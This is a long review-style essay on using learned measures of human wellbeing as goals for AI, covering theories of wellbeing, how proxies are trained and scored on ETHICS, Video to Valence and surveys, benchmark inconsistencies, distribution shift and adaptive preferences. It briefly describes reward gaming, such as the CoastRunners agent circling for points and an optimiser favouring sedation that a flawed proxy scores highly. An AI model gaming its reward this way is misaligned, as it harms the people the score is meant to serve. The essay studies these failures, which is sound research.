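# Learned measures of human wellbeing as goals for AI, and how they generalise

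## What a learned wellbeing proxy is, and the roles it could play in an AI

A learned wellbeing proxy is a machine-learning model that scores how well a person's life is going, or how well it would go in a described situation. Developers train it on people's reports about their own lives, ratings of written scenarios, or records such as health and employment histories. These models interest researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the right goals, because an AI that acts on its own needs some way to rank outcomes. A wellbeing score could serve as the system's value specification, meaning whatever supplies that ranking.

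Since April 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has included four wellbeing questions in its Annual Population Survey. People rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile the things they do feel, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday (HM Treasury, *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal*, 2021). Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the life-satisfaction answer from a respondent's job, income, health and neighbourhood, and an AI then uses the model to choose between two policies of equal cost. For a retraining scheme, the model predicts a gain of 0.3 points for each of 10,000 people over two years. For a set of new parks, it predicts 0.05 points for each of 100,000 people over one year. Multiplying points by people and years gives 6,000 for the retraining scheme and 5,000 for the parks, so the AI picks the retraining scheme.

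British officials already make a similar calculation. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for judging spending proposals, allows them to estimate from surveys how life satisfaction varies with circumstances such as unemployment, and to use the result to predict a proposal's effects. Their unit is the WELLBY, a change of one point on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. But they cannot decide by ranking summary figures alone. They must also weigh the effects they cannot price, the spread of gains and losses between groups, and the risks, none of which the AI in the example did.

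### Wellbeing, flourishing and life satisfaction

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). A gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it benefits the giver, but it adds to the giver's wellbeing only if it benefits them. Theories of wellbeing fall into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they lay plugged in and believed the experiences were real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, and hedonists have to explain why he was wrong.

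According to desire theorists, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Someone on the experience machine who wants to write a novel only seems to write one, so that desire goes unmet. Economists adopted this view because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasures are hard to measure and harder to compare between people. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for the next dose every morning. An addict with a secure supply satisfies many desires but seems no better off. Some desire theorists therefore count only what a person would want if fully informed. They still have to account for John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who, even when fully informed, wants above all to count blades of grass.

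Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics find this elitist. Defenders can answer by adding autonomy to the list, or by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

Flourishing is a broader and more practical term. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) uses the definition of the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who takes it to mean that all aspects of a person's life are good, including the setting they live in. VanderWeele measures flourishing in six domains. Five are ends in themselves: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. He treats the sixth, financial security, as a means to the other five. The list looks most like an objective list theory, though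 its makers defend it on the grounds that nearly everyone wants the things on it.

Life satisfaction is narrower: it is a person's own rating of their life as a whole. Because it is a judgement, it matches none of the three theories exactly. Supporters of each theory can treat it as evidence of wellbeing, but they disagree about how much it is worth. Someone on the experience machine would presumably rate their life 10 out of 10, which a hedonist can accept as accurate but an objective list theorist cannot. HM Treasury's guidance opens with the statement that wellbeing "is about how people feel", which comes close to settling this philosophical dispute through the choice of measure.

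### Why aim at wellbeing

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes a careful case for wellbeing as a target for AI by finding fault with the alternatives. An AI that follows instructions may do exactly what it was told without achieving what was wanted. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. Following the user's intentions is better, but people form foolish and harmful intentions, and a system working at superhuman speed would face many choices about which nobody had formed any intention.

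An AI could instead infer preferences from behaviour. There is plenty of data, but many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and everyday choices reveal little about what people would want in rare situations such as emergencies. A more serious problem is that preferences are not always a good guide to what an AI should do. People want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and some want to see others fail. Gabriel also cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with misfortune may accept deprivation more easily. Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors, but, as David Hume pointed out, a perfectly informed and efficient reasoner can still have terrible goals.

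Chatbots are a familiar example of the gap between preference and wellbeing. Developers train them partly on which of two replies people prefer, but Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues note in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that users may prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to real understanding.

Gabriel considers an AI that does what is objectively in a person's interest. Such an AI would not help its user to self-harm, and in a group it would be less likely to injure one person for the sake of another. Researchers can gather evidence about what makes lives go well. He also thinks that people disagree about wellbeing within fairly narrow limits, since most accept that health, security, relationships and autonomy are part of it. Much depends on this last claim, and it is truer of what wellbeing includes than of how much each part matters. Two people can agree that health and autonomy both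 matter but disagree entirely about how much of one to give up for the other, and a single wellbeing score has to settle that trade-off.

Gabriel argues that wellbeing is not enough, because an act can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. A person may benefit from stealing without having a right to steal, and a society may gain by wrongly punishing an innocent scapegoat. The idea of wellbeing also doesn't settle whether future people and animals count, or what the natural world is worth apart from its use to anyone. He ends by recommending principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He still holds, as a rough boundary, that AI should not act in ways that harm people's interests.

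In *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, published in The Gradient, Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo argue that economic growth, education and democracy matter because of how they affect people's experience of life, so any discussion of beneficial AI must eventually address wellbeing. They do not see the lack of consensus among philosophers as a serious obstacle, because humanity has sometimes flourished without one and there is wide agreement on concrete ingredients such as supportive relationships and engaging work. They accept imperfect measures, provided that developers remember they are measures. For example, a measure that omitted autonomy could lead to AI that makes people "happy" by taking decisions away from them. They want many measures, open to revision, and do not want any of them to become a direct target of optimisation. Their argument and Gabriel's both favour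 wellbeing, but neither shows that an AI should maximise a learned score of it.

### From a life to a score

There is a gap between wellbeing and its learned proxy because nobody can observe wellbeing directly, as *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) stresses. A life goes well or badly for the person living it, and that person reports something about it. A researcher turns the report into a label, the value that the model should reproduce, and the model then produces its own number.

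An experiment in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) illustrates all of these stages. The researchers drew 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and turned facts about each one into a written description. They then asked language models how satisfied "this person" was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10, and compared the replies with the respondents' own answers.

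Each link can fail even when the others hold. Sen's deprived person may report being content with a life that an outsider would hesitate to call good; the faults of self-reports need their own section. The developer then chooses how to turn reports into labels. In the British survey, someone can give 8 for satisfaction and 9 for anxiety, and a developer who trains on satisfaction alone labels that person an 8. The last link, from label to output, fails whenever the model lacks the facts that matter. A model given only age, job and income predicts the same score for two people who match on all three, even if one is happily married and the other is afraid to go home.

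Developers usually test only how well the model predicts reports of wellbeing. They hide some of the reports used as labels, ask the model to predict them, and publish the accuracy. A model could pass that test perfectly and still track wellbeing poorly, because the reports themselves may be inaccurate.

### Four roles

How much these failures matter depends on how the AI uses the score. It could do so in four ways, each of which leaves more of the decision to the model than the one before.

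The most modest role for a wellbeing proxy is as a measure that people use to evaluate an AI before deciding for themselves what to do. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and had other language models, prompted to act as experts, judge the free-text answers. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so that a very low score in one dimension sharply lowers the overall score. The best models scored 72 out of 100. The researchers had added a seventh dimension, faith and spirituality, to VanderWeele's six domains, although he regards it as a pathway to flourishing and not as a component of it. It was one of the dimensions in which the models did worst, so the overall score depends partly on a contestable decision about what to count. The researchers also graded only the models' answers,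 and didn't check whether people who received such answers went on to live better.

As a filter, the score blocks or discourages bad actions and leaves the AI's goal alone. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook section, describes an "artificial conscience" of this kind. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward, assigns to each action *a* in a situation *s* a value Q(*s*, *a*), the reward it expects to follow. A separate wellbeing model gives the outcome a score U. If U falls below a threshold τ, the agent subtracts a penalty γ:

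Q′(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − γ if U < τ, and Q′(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) otherwise.

In a real case cited in the textbook, Amazon's Alexa suggested to a ten-year-old girl that she touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted charger. A wellbeing model that scored this suggestion at −6 would have flagged it. Detecting harmful suggestions is the role that fits Gabriel's boundary.

Using the proxy as a training reward goes further, because the score then shapes what the AI learns to do. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, argues that current training counts whatever the user endorses at the end of a turn as success, and proposes using delayed outcomes such as regret or progress towards goals. Lehman and Ngo concede that developers cannot wait decades for feedback, and suggest short-term stand-ins such as the quality of a person's close relationships.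 The reward is then a proxy for later reports, which are themselves a proxy for wellbeing.

Last comes the final objective, where the AI ranks every available action by its effect on the score and has no other aim. Reward and objective can come apart. A model trained on a reward may end up pursuing something that merely went along with it during training, as Laukkonen and colleagues point out. Ruan and colleagues nevertheless write down a formula that runs from one to the other:

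R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement or output, F is aggregate flourishing, and α and β are weights. They propose that as AI brings abundance, β should approach 1, making flourishing the dominant goal. In the same paper, they say that the weights have not been calibrated empirically and that the framework is not ready to serve as an AI's reward function. Specifying such an objective would also require deciding how much present pain a later benefit justifies, how much future people count, and what risks to take on others' behalf. Laukkonen and colleagues object to treating wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise, because they think people should decide for themselves how to live.

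A proxy that works in one role may not work in another. Suppose the British survey model has a single fault: it gives a town of mildly sedated people a 9. Researchers who use it to compare existing AI systems would not notice, because none of those systems sedates anyone. If the model were used to filter an AI's proposals, it would let sedation through, but this would do damage only if the AI had some other reason to propose it. Used as a reward, the model would reinforce any step towards sedation that came up in training. For an AI with the score as its final objective, sedation might be the best plan. The model is equally accurate in all four cases, but they differ in how hard the AI or its training process searches for situations that the model scores wrongly.

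### Distribution shift

A model's accuracy describes how well it did on cases like those its makers tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. The survey model, for example, learned from people living in Britain in certain years, but someone may ask it about farmers in Kenya, Britain in 2045, or a policy no government has tried.

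Sometimes only the mix of cases has changed, as when a town has far more ninety-year-olds than the survey did. In concept shift, the right answer has changed for the same facts. Living alone at thirty might go with loneliness in one place and ordinary independence in another, and a model that learned the first pattern will underestimate the wellbeing of contented people in the second place. Neither kind of change guarantees a mistake, since some of what a model has learned may hold everywhere, but it is hard to know which parts.

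Economists meet the same problem when they borrow a figure from an old study. The Green Book warns officials that a standard price may come from a context significantly different from that of their proposal, and asks them to review the studies behind it. An official who reviews them can hesitate to use the price. Unless its makers have built in a warning, the survey model outputs 7.2 for an unfamiliar case just as it would for a familiar one, with nothing to show that the case is unfamiliar.

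An AI that acts on the proxy's score also causes distribution shift, because its policy choices determine the cases the proxy is applied to, whereas researchers who use the proxy only as a measure apply it to cases that arise independently. For example, a single retraining scheme leaves the labour market much as it was when the survey was taken. But if the AI runs that scheme in every town, year after year, because it keeps scoring highest, the result is a labour market that no respondent had lived in at the time of the survey.

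## How wellbeing proxies are trained and how well they predict

In the British survey, respondents supply the numbers that a model learns to predict. Written scenarios come without numbers, and raters are less consistent when they score scenarios on a scale than when they choose the better of two. Several of the best-known wellbeing proxies therefore learn from rankings and convert them into a numerical score.

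### From rankings to a score

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short scenarios for testing what language models know about everyday morality. Its utilitarianism section contains about 23,000 pairs of scenarios. Online workers wrote each pair and ranked the two scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, taking the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, someone bites into either an apple or a Tide pod (a capsule of laundry detergent) and finds it sour. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers removed those with substantial disagreement. The section uses pleasantness as a proxy for wellbeing, in line with the hedonist view.

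Training then goes as follows. The model reads scenario *a* by itself and outputs a number, W(*a*). It does the same for scenario *b*. The training program subtracts one from the other and feeds the gap into the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The result counts as the model's probability that people rank *b* above *a*:

*p* = σ(W(*b*) − W(*a*))

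Let *y* be 1 if the workers ranked *b* higher and 0 if they ranked *a* higher. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the probability fits the ranking:

L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Two equal scores give *p* = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 whichever way the workers voted. If *b* scores 3.3 points higher and the workers also preferred *b*, the loss is only 0.04, but if they preferred the other scenario, it is 3.3. After each batch of pairs, the program adjusts the model to reduce the loss, pushing the preferred scenario's score up and the other one's down. The biggest adjustments come from pairs where the model scored the wrong scenario much higher. After training, the model can score a scenario that nobody has ranked.

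Hendrycks and colleagues tried this on a trolley problem with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. A train is heading for three people, and the narrator can pull a lever to send it towards one person instead. The model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and not pulling it at −7.9. The gap is 3.3, and σ(3.3) is about 0.96, so the model in effect predicts a 96% chance that raters would prefer the scenario where the narrator pulls the lever. The researchers describe this ranking as consistent with utilitarianism.

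Two scores are weak evidence for that. The workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, here the person holding the lever, so the scores may have little to do with how many people die. The same model scored "Everyone on Earth died" above the narrator having a severe car accident. It also gave 15.2 to winning $100,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101, a gap of 3.7, which is wider than the one in the trolley problem. This means the model gave a higher probability to people preferring the smaller prize than to people preferring to save the three.

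Better models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but some limits come from the method itself. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a score of zero has no special meaning. The AI Safety Book gives a score of −6 for touching a coin to a charger's exposed prongs, but a developer can interpret that score only by comparing it with the scores of other scenarios. The same is true of the threshold τ in the book's artificial conscience.

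The size of the gap between two situations reflects how predictable their ranking is, not how much better one is than the other. Almost everyone would rather win $101,000 than $100,000, so a model that fitted people's rankings perfectly would put a large gap between the two, even though the extra $1,000 would hardly change the winner's life. An AI that added up such gaps across a population would overvalue small, obvious improvements.

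### Rankings of text and video since 2020

In 2020, the best model on the utilitarianism pairs was ALBERT-xxlarge, which ranked 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, followed by RoBERTa-large at 79.5%. Guessing gets 50%. A simple baseline that averaged word vectors and ignored word order got 67.9%, so a fair part of the task is recognising words with bad associations, such as "cancer".

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, used the same loss on video. Their Video to Valence dataset contains 26,670 silent clips, averaging about 14 seconds, and workers judged which of two clips was more pleasant to watch. The researchers tended to pair clips that aroused similar emotions, because a model learns little from comparing a joyful clip with a frightening one. Six workers judged each pair. If they largely agreed, three more workers judged it, and the researchers kept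 the pair only if at least eight of the nine gave the same answer.

The best model ranked 86.7% of the test pairs correctly. Most of its skill came from earlier training on Kinetics, a collection of videos labelled by the action they show. Without that training, the same model got 63.4%. Knowing what people are doing in a clip evidently helps a lot in predicting how pleasant it is to watch. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues predicted the rankings from the emotions that other viewers had reported. The amount of joy a clip aroused was almost useless on its own (51%), but all 27 recorded emotions together gave 89.6%.

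The model did much worse when it had to put three or four clips in order. It got the whole order right for 44.6% of the lists, where guessing would get 17%. These lists must have contained harder comparisons than the ordinary test pairs. A list of four has three neighbouring pairs, so if the model got each pair wrong only 13.3% of the time, as it did on the test pairs, at most 40% of the lists could contain a mistake, but more than half did. An AI choosing between many plans needs an ordering like this, and accuracy on pairs overstates how good that ordering will be.

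Both experiments trained models on thousands of rankings. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested how much a language model learns about pleasantness from ordinary text alone. They took the model's embeddings of the ETHICS scenarios, which are long lists of numbers representing each passage, and used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the embeddings varied most. They used the workers' rankings only to learn which end of that direction was pleasant and where to draw the boundary. With an OpenAI embedding model, the scenarios' positions along this direction ranked 73.9% of pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older model trained on the full set of rankings, had reached 74.6%. With 300 directions instead of one, the best setup reached 81.8%.

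Some language models have a rough scale of pleasantness before anyone trains them to produce one. This is a little less surprising given that the workers had written the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so a method that looks for the main difference between scenarios was likely to find pleasantness. Freire and colleagues point out that choosing the scenarios is itself a form of supervision.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 result of 88%, which other researchers got from GPT-4 through careful prompting. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tests newer open models in six languages and scores them by weighted F1, where 1 is perfect. In English, Llama 3.3-70B gets 0.87 on the utilitarianism questions and Qwen3.5-27B gets about 0.9, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gets about 0.6.

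Models can also label the scenarios themselves, without human rankings. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses an algorithm that searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others and none contradict each other. For example, the labels cannot rank A above B and also B above A. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-70B on a sample of the utilitarianism questions from 76% to 82%. On questions about justice and duty, the same model reached about 94%.

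Utilitarianism was the weakest of the four categories for every model Alizadeh and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences across many people, but the questions only require judging which of two scenes is more pleasant for one person. A simpler explanation is that people disagree about the answers. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, measured agreement between annotators using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa averaged 0.61 across categories but was 0.18 for utilitarianism. If people disagree that much about everyday pleasantness, the high scores on ETHICS and Video to Valence are partly due to the removal of contested pairs, and a model that scored 100% would have learned only the comparisons on which people agree.

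### Predicting how people rate their own lives

Survey answers are harder to predict, because two people in the same circumstances often give different answers. Researchers usually report a model's accuracy as R-squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that the model accounts for. R-squared is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a model that predicts every answer exactly.

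Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, made the most thorough attempt so far. They used surveys from 2010 to 2018 of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States, training models on 80% of each sample and testing them on the rest. They compared ordinary linear regression with several machine-learning methods. The best of these was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

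They also varied how much information the models received. A restricted set of variables covered the usual topics of wellbeing research, such as age, income, health, marriage and employment. An extended set included nearly everything in the survey except questions too similar to the one being predicted, such as satisfaction with particular areas of life. This came to about 450 variables in Germany and Britain and 67 in the United States. The extended models used a single wave of each survey, so the highest figures come from far fewer than a million people.

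| R-squared on unseen respondents | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, restricted facts | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gradient boosting, restricted facts | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Linear regression, extended facts | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Gradient boosting, extended facts | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Giving the models more facts improved prediction much more than using a cleverer algorithm. In *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity*, a study of 1,479 adults in north-western Tunisia, Saidane, Guelmami and colleagues (2026) also found that linear regression predicted life satisfaction as well as any of their machine-learning methods. The R-squared was only 0.13, even though the models were given each person's level of psychological distress.

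Oparina and colleagues think models trained on current surveys can explain at most about 30% of the variation in life satisfaction. They compare this with an upper limit set by how consistently people answer the same question. People's answers vary as their moods change, and earlier research put the correlation between two answers from the same person at 0.59. On the usual assumptions, this means no model can explain more than 59% of the variation, so the best models explain about half of what is predictable.

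The achievement looks smaller when measured in points on the scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, predicting the average for everyone gives a typical error of 2 points. An R-squared of 0.30 reduces that error to about 1.7, and a model at the ceiling would still be off by about 1.3. An AI couldn't learn much from such imprecise predictions about how a particular person's life is going. The imprecision matters less for decisions about large groups, because averaging over 10,000 people nearly cancels errors that are unrelated to one another, though it doesn't remove errors that run in the same direction for the whole group.

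Good relationships, health problems that limit what people can do, and personality traits such as a tendency to worry were among the best predictors. An AI could do something about the first two. But a tendency to worry may lower a person's wellbeing or only the score they report, and it helps a model predict the score either way. The ceiling on accuracy, which comes from asking people twice, doesn't distinguish these cases, because someone who habitually answers one point too low does so both times. These correlations also don't show what would happen if an AI changed any of these factors.

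General-purpose language models can make the same predictions from written descriptions of respondents, without training on the survey. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* did this with four models in 2025. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) did it with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, for 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories.

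All six models overstated the link between income and life satisfaction. Respondents placed their household income on a ten-step scale, and each step up went with an extra 0.22 points of life satisfaction in the real answers, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 points in the models' predictions. Within income groups, the predictions also varied too little, with a spread 24% to 60% smaller than that of the real answers.

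A good predictor should produce some of that shrinkage. A model that has only part of the relevant information should make predictions close to the average, and if it is well calibrated with an R-squared of 0.30, their spread would be about 45% smaller than that of the true values. The shrinkage does harm when someone treats the predictions as people's actual satisfaction. An official who used them to count citizens with very low satisfaction could get the number badly wrong, and an AI that used them to give priority to the worst off would overlook many of those people.

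### Predicting from life records

Surveys measure people at one moment. Some researchers have instead used records that span years, hoping that a longer history would make people's lives easier to predict.

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a public contest to predict life outcomes. It drew on a study of more than 4,000 American families with children born around 2000. The 160 teams used thousands of facts about each family, from the child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or was short of basic necessities, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The best entries reached an R-squared of about 0.2 for material hardship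 and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes, which was only slightly better than a simple model with four predictors.

*Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) presents life2vec, a model trained on Danish national registers. It treats each life as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, jobs and changes in income, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. Life2vec was more accurate than the comparison methods at predicting which people between 35 and 65 would die within the following four years. It also predicted answers to questions about extraversion.

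Neither project predicted how people rated their lives. Early death, eviction and poor grades all bear on wellbeing, but someone would have to decide how much each counts before a model could turn a life record into a wellbeing score. The alternative is to link the records to people's own ratings and train the model to predict those. Its accuracy would then have the same upper limit as that of survey models, however detailed the records were.

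### Language models as judges

A developer can also skip the training and ask an existing language model to apply a written standard, as Hilliard and colleagues do in the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The benchmark scores AI systems' answers, while the models above score lives or scenarios. A developer could still use the same judges to supply a training reward.

About seven in ten of its 1,229 questions have a fixed right answer. Many come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy. The others ask for advice, for example on how to tell whether you are becoming too isolated. The judge for each dimension answers 25 yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether the person could act on it. Every yes adds or subtracts points. Promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100 points, far more than a reply can earn from everything else, and any total below zero becomes zero.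 A reply that declines to help also gets zero, the same score as a dangerous one.

Each dimension gets one score for the questions with fixed answers, one for the advice, and one for how well advice on other subjects served that dimension. OpenAI's o3, the top model in the original test, scored 74, 43 and 25 for faith. The benchmark multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which gives 43, where an ordinary average would give 47. It combines the seven dimensions in the same way.

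The judges' scores are open to doubt. On happiness, they scored Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the test, at 58 and o3 at 56. On health advice, they scored Llama 3.2 1B at 88 and o3 at 92, although Llama 3.2 1B got only 23% of the factual health questions right and o3 got 78%. Unless medical knowledge makes almost no difference to health advice, the judges must have been rewarding something else, perhaps a warm and practical tone. Hilliard and colleagues planned to compare the judges with human experts but had not done so when they published.

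Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, has since revised it. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) describes a set of 807 questions, so later scores are not comparable with o3's original score of 72. In Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, four OpenAI models scored highest of the 36 models, with 83 or 84 points. The average across all models was highest for finances and relationships (84 each) and lowest for character (70).

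Only five models appeared in both the December and June rounds, and some of their results changed in ways that are hard to explain. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer questions about character fell from 83% to 37%. The judges cannot have caused that drop, because these questions have an answer key. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, scored zero on several questions about faith in December and between 70 and 90 on the same questions in June. The faith judge also rated many more of the model's other answers as relevant to faith. Gloo kept the same judge models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and says it doesn't know why this happened.

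The same report shows how much scores depend on the written standard. Gloo runs a second version of the benchmark that assesses the same seven dimensions from a Christian point of view. The average score for faith was 80 on the general version and 50 on the Christian one. The ranking of the models changed too. GPT OSS 120B led the general version with 84 but scored 70 on the Christian one, where GPT-5 Mini shared first place with 78, down from 82. A developer who trained an AI on either score would be choosing between two ideas of a good life, though both are called flourishing. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) responds to such differences by keeping its list of domains open to additions and revisions.

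### What held-out accuracy shows

Researchers tested most of the trained models on held-out cases, which were not used in training. If a model does well on these cases, it has learned a pattern that holds for new cases from the same source, rather than simply memorising its training examples.

The pattern may still be superficial. Hendrycks and colleagues made a second, harder test by filtering out examples that models could get right from misleading cues. Accuracy on the utilitarianism pairs fell from 79.5% to 62.9% for RoBERTa-large, and from 74.6% to 49.1% for BERT-large, which is no better than guessing. This filtering is meant to make models fail, so the harder test probably exaggerates the problem. But GPT-3, which was given only a few examples in its prompt, fell by less, from 73.7% to 64.8%. This suggests that some of what the other models learned from thousands of pairs was specific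 to how workers wrote them.

Held-out accuracy is also weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of changing someone's circumstances, which an AI must do to choose a policy. In a follow-up experiment, Powdthavee gave Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 2,000 respondents and set each respondent's income to all ten levels in turn. Predicted life satisfaction rose strongly with income. Survey data can't be used to check those predictions, because each respondent reported only one income and one life satisfaction score, so a model could predict the real scores well and still be wrong about the effect of a pay rise.

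A proxy's accuracy is averaged over all the cases in a test, but an AI that follows the proxy acts on the option the proxy ranks first. Suppose a proxy ranks 1,000 plans and puts 999 of them in the right order, but places the worst plan at the top. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, it misorders only the 999 that include the worst plan. Its accuracy on pairs is therefore 99.8%, yet an AI that follows it will carry out the worst plan.

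## What the labels leave out: reports, causes and the sum over many people

Suppose a developer removed every mistake of this kind and had a proxy that predicted each person's life-satisfaction answer exactly. An AI using it would still need to determine whether the answers match how well people's lives are going, how its actions would change them, and how to weigh one person's answer against another's.

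### Satisfied people who may be badly off

Philosophers have invented several characters who would rate their lives highly even though those lives don't seem good. Theories of wellbeing differ clearly on three of them: someone on Nozick's experience machine, someone who has grown used to deprivation, and Rawls's mathematician, who happily counts blades of grass.

| How is life going for... | Hedonists | Desire theorists | Objective list theorists |
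|---|---|---|---|
| someone on the experience machine? | Very well | Badly if they wanted a real life, well if they wanted only the experiences | Badly, since they lack real friends, knowledge and achievements |
| a poor, ill and overworked person who is content? | Well, if they really feel content | Well, unless only the desires they would have formed in better conditions count | Badly, since they lack health and freedom |
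| the contented grass-counter? | Well | Well, even if only fully informed desires count | Badly, or much worse than it could |

A perfect predictor of reports would give all three a high score, so it would agree with the hedonists in every row.

The usual reason for rejecting the hedonists' verdict on the machine is that most people say they wouldn't plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites a study by Dan Weijers in which 84% refused. But the answers depend heavily on the question. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already on the machine, only 13% chose reality. When Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half their time plugged in, 55% chose the machine. Critics conclude that the original refusals were due in large part to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are.

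Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks this misses Nozick's point. The argument needs only the premises that plugging in would not be best for a person and that hedonism implies it would be. Asking people what they would choose is just a way to get them to consider the first premise. Someone might refuse out of fear and still be right that the machine wouldn't be best for them, although Bramble accepts that fear could distort this judgement too. He also thinks the machine is a problem for desire theorists, because a person who would gladly plug in seems to be missing out on something even though they are getting what they want.

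Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is more useful for thinking about proxies, because it involves no exotic technology. The businessman believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are pretending for their own gain. His life feels exactly like that of a man who really is loved and respected, so the two men would give the same rating. A model trained on their ratings couldn't learn that one life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people favour the honest life for moral reasons, since the man living it does more for the world. If that is the reason, the model has missed nothing about wellbeing. But if the honest life is better for the man himself, an AI that followed the score would treat affection and a convincing imitation of it as equally good, and the imitation might be easier to supply.

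### Getting used to deprivation

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only valuable thing. He also distinguishes being satisfied from judging that one has what matters. A person can learn to be happy without something they still value, and a survey that asks only how satisfied they are won't show that anything is missing.

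Using desires instead doesn't solve the problem, because people also adapt what they want. Ingrid Robeyns compares several accounts of these "adaptive preferences" in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He treats adaptation as an unconscious way of relieving frustration, and makes no claim about whether the fox is badly off. Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and wouldn't have formed in good ones.

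Martha Nussbaum starts from a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she admits that many women haven't wanted some of these things for themselves. Part of her answer is that governments should make sure people have each capability and let them choose whether to use it.

A developer who wanted to correct the labels would need different data depending on the account they used. Elster's requires a history of how the person came to want what they want. Khader's and Nussbaum's require a view of flourishing that doesn't come from the person's own answers, so the developer would no longer be learning what is good from reports.

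Correcting for adaptation can also go too far. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to judge whether it is one of them. Someone who goes blind and comes to love music more than painting has an adapted preference that needs no correction. Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that if something is wrong with a contented but deprived life, adaptation isn't what makes it wrong. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies that some of these preferences do involve a mistake in reasoning. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, warns that treating adaptation as a lack of autonomy encourages people to discount what the deprived say about their own lives.

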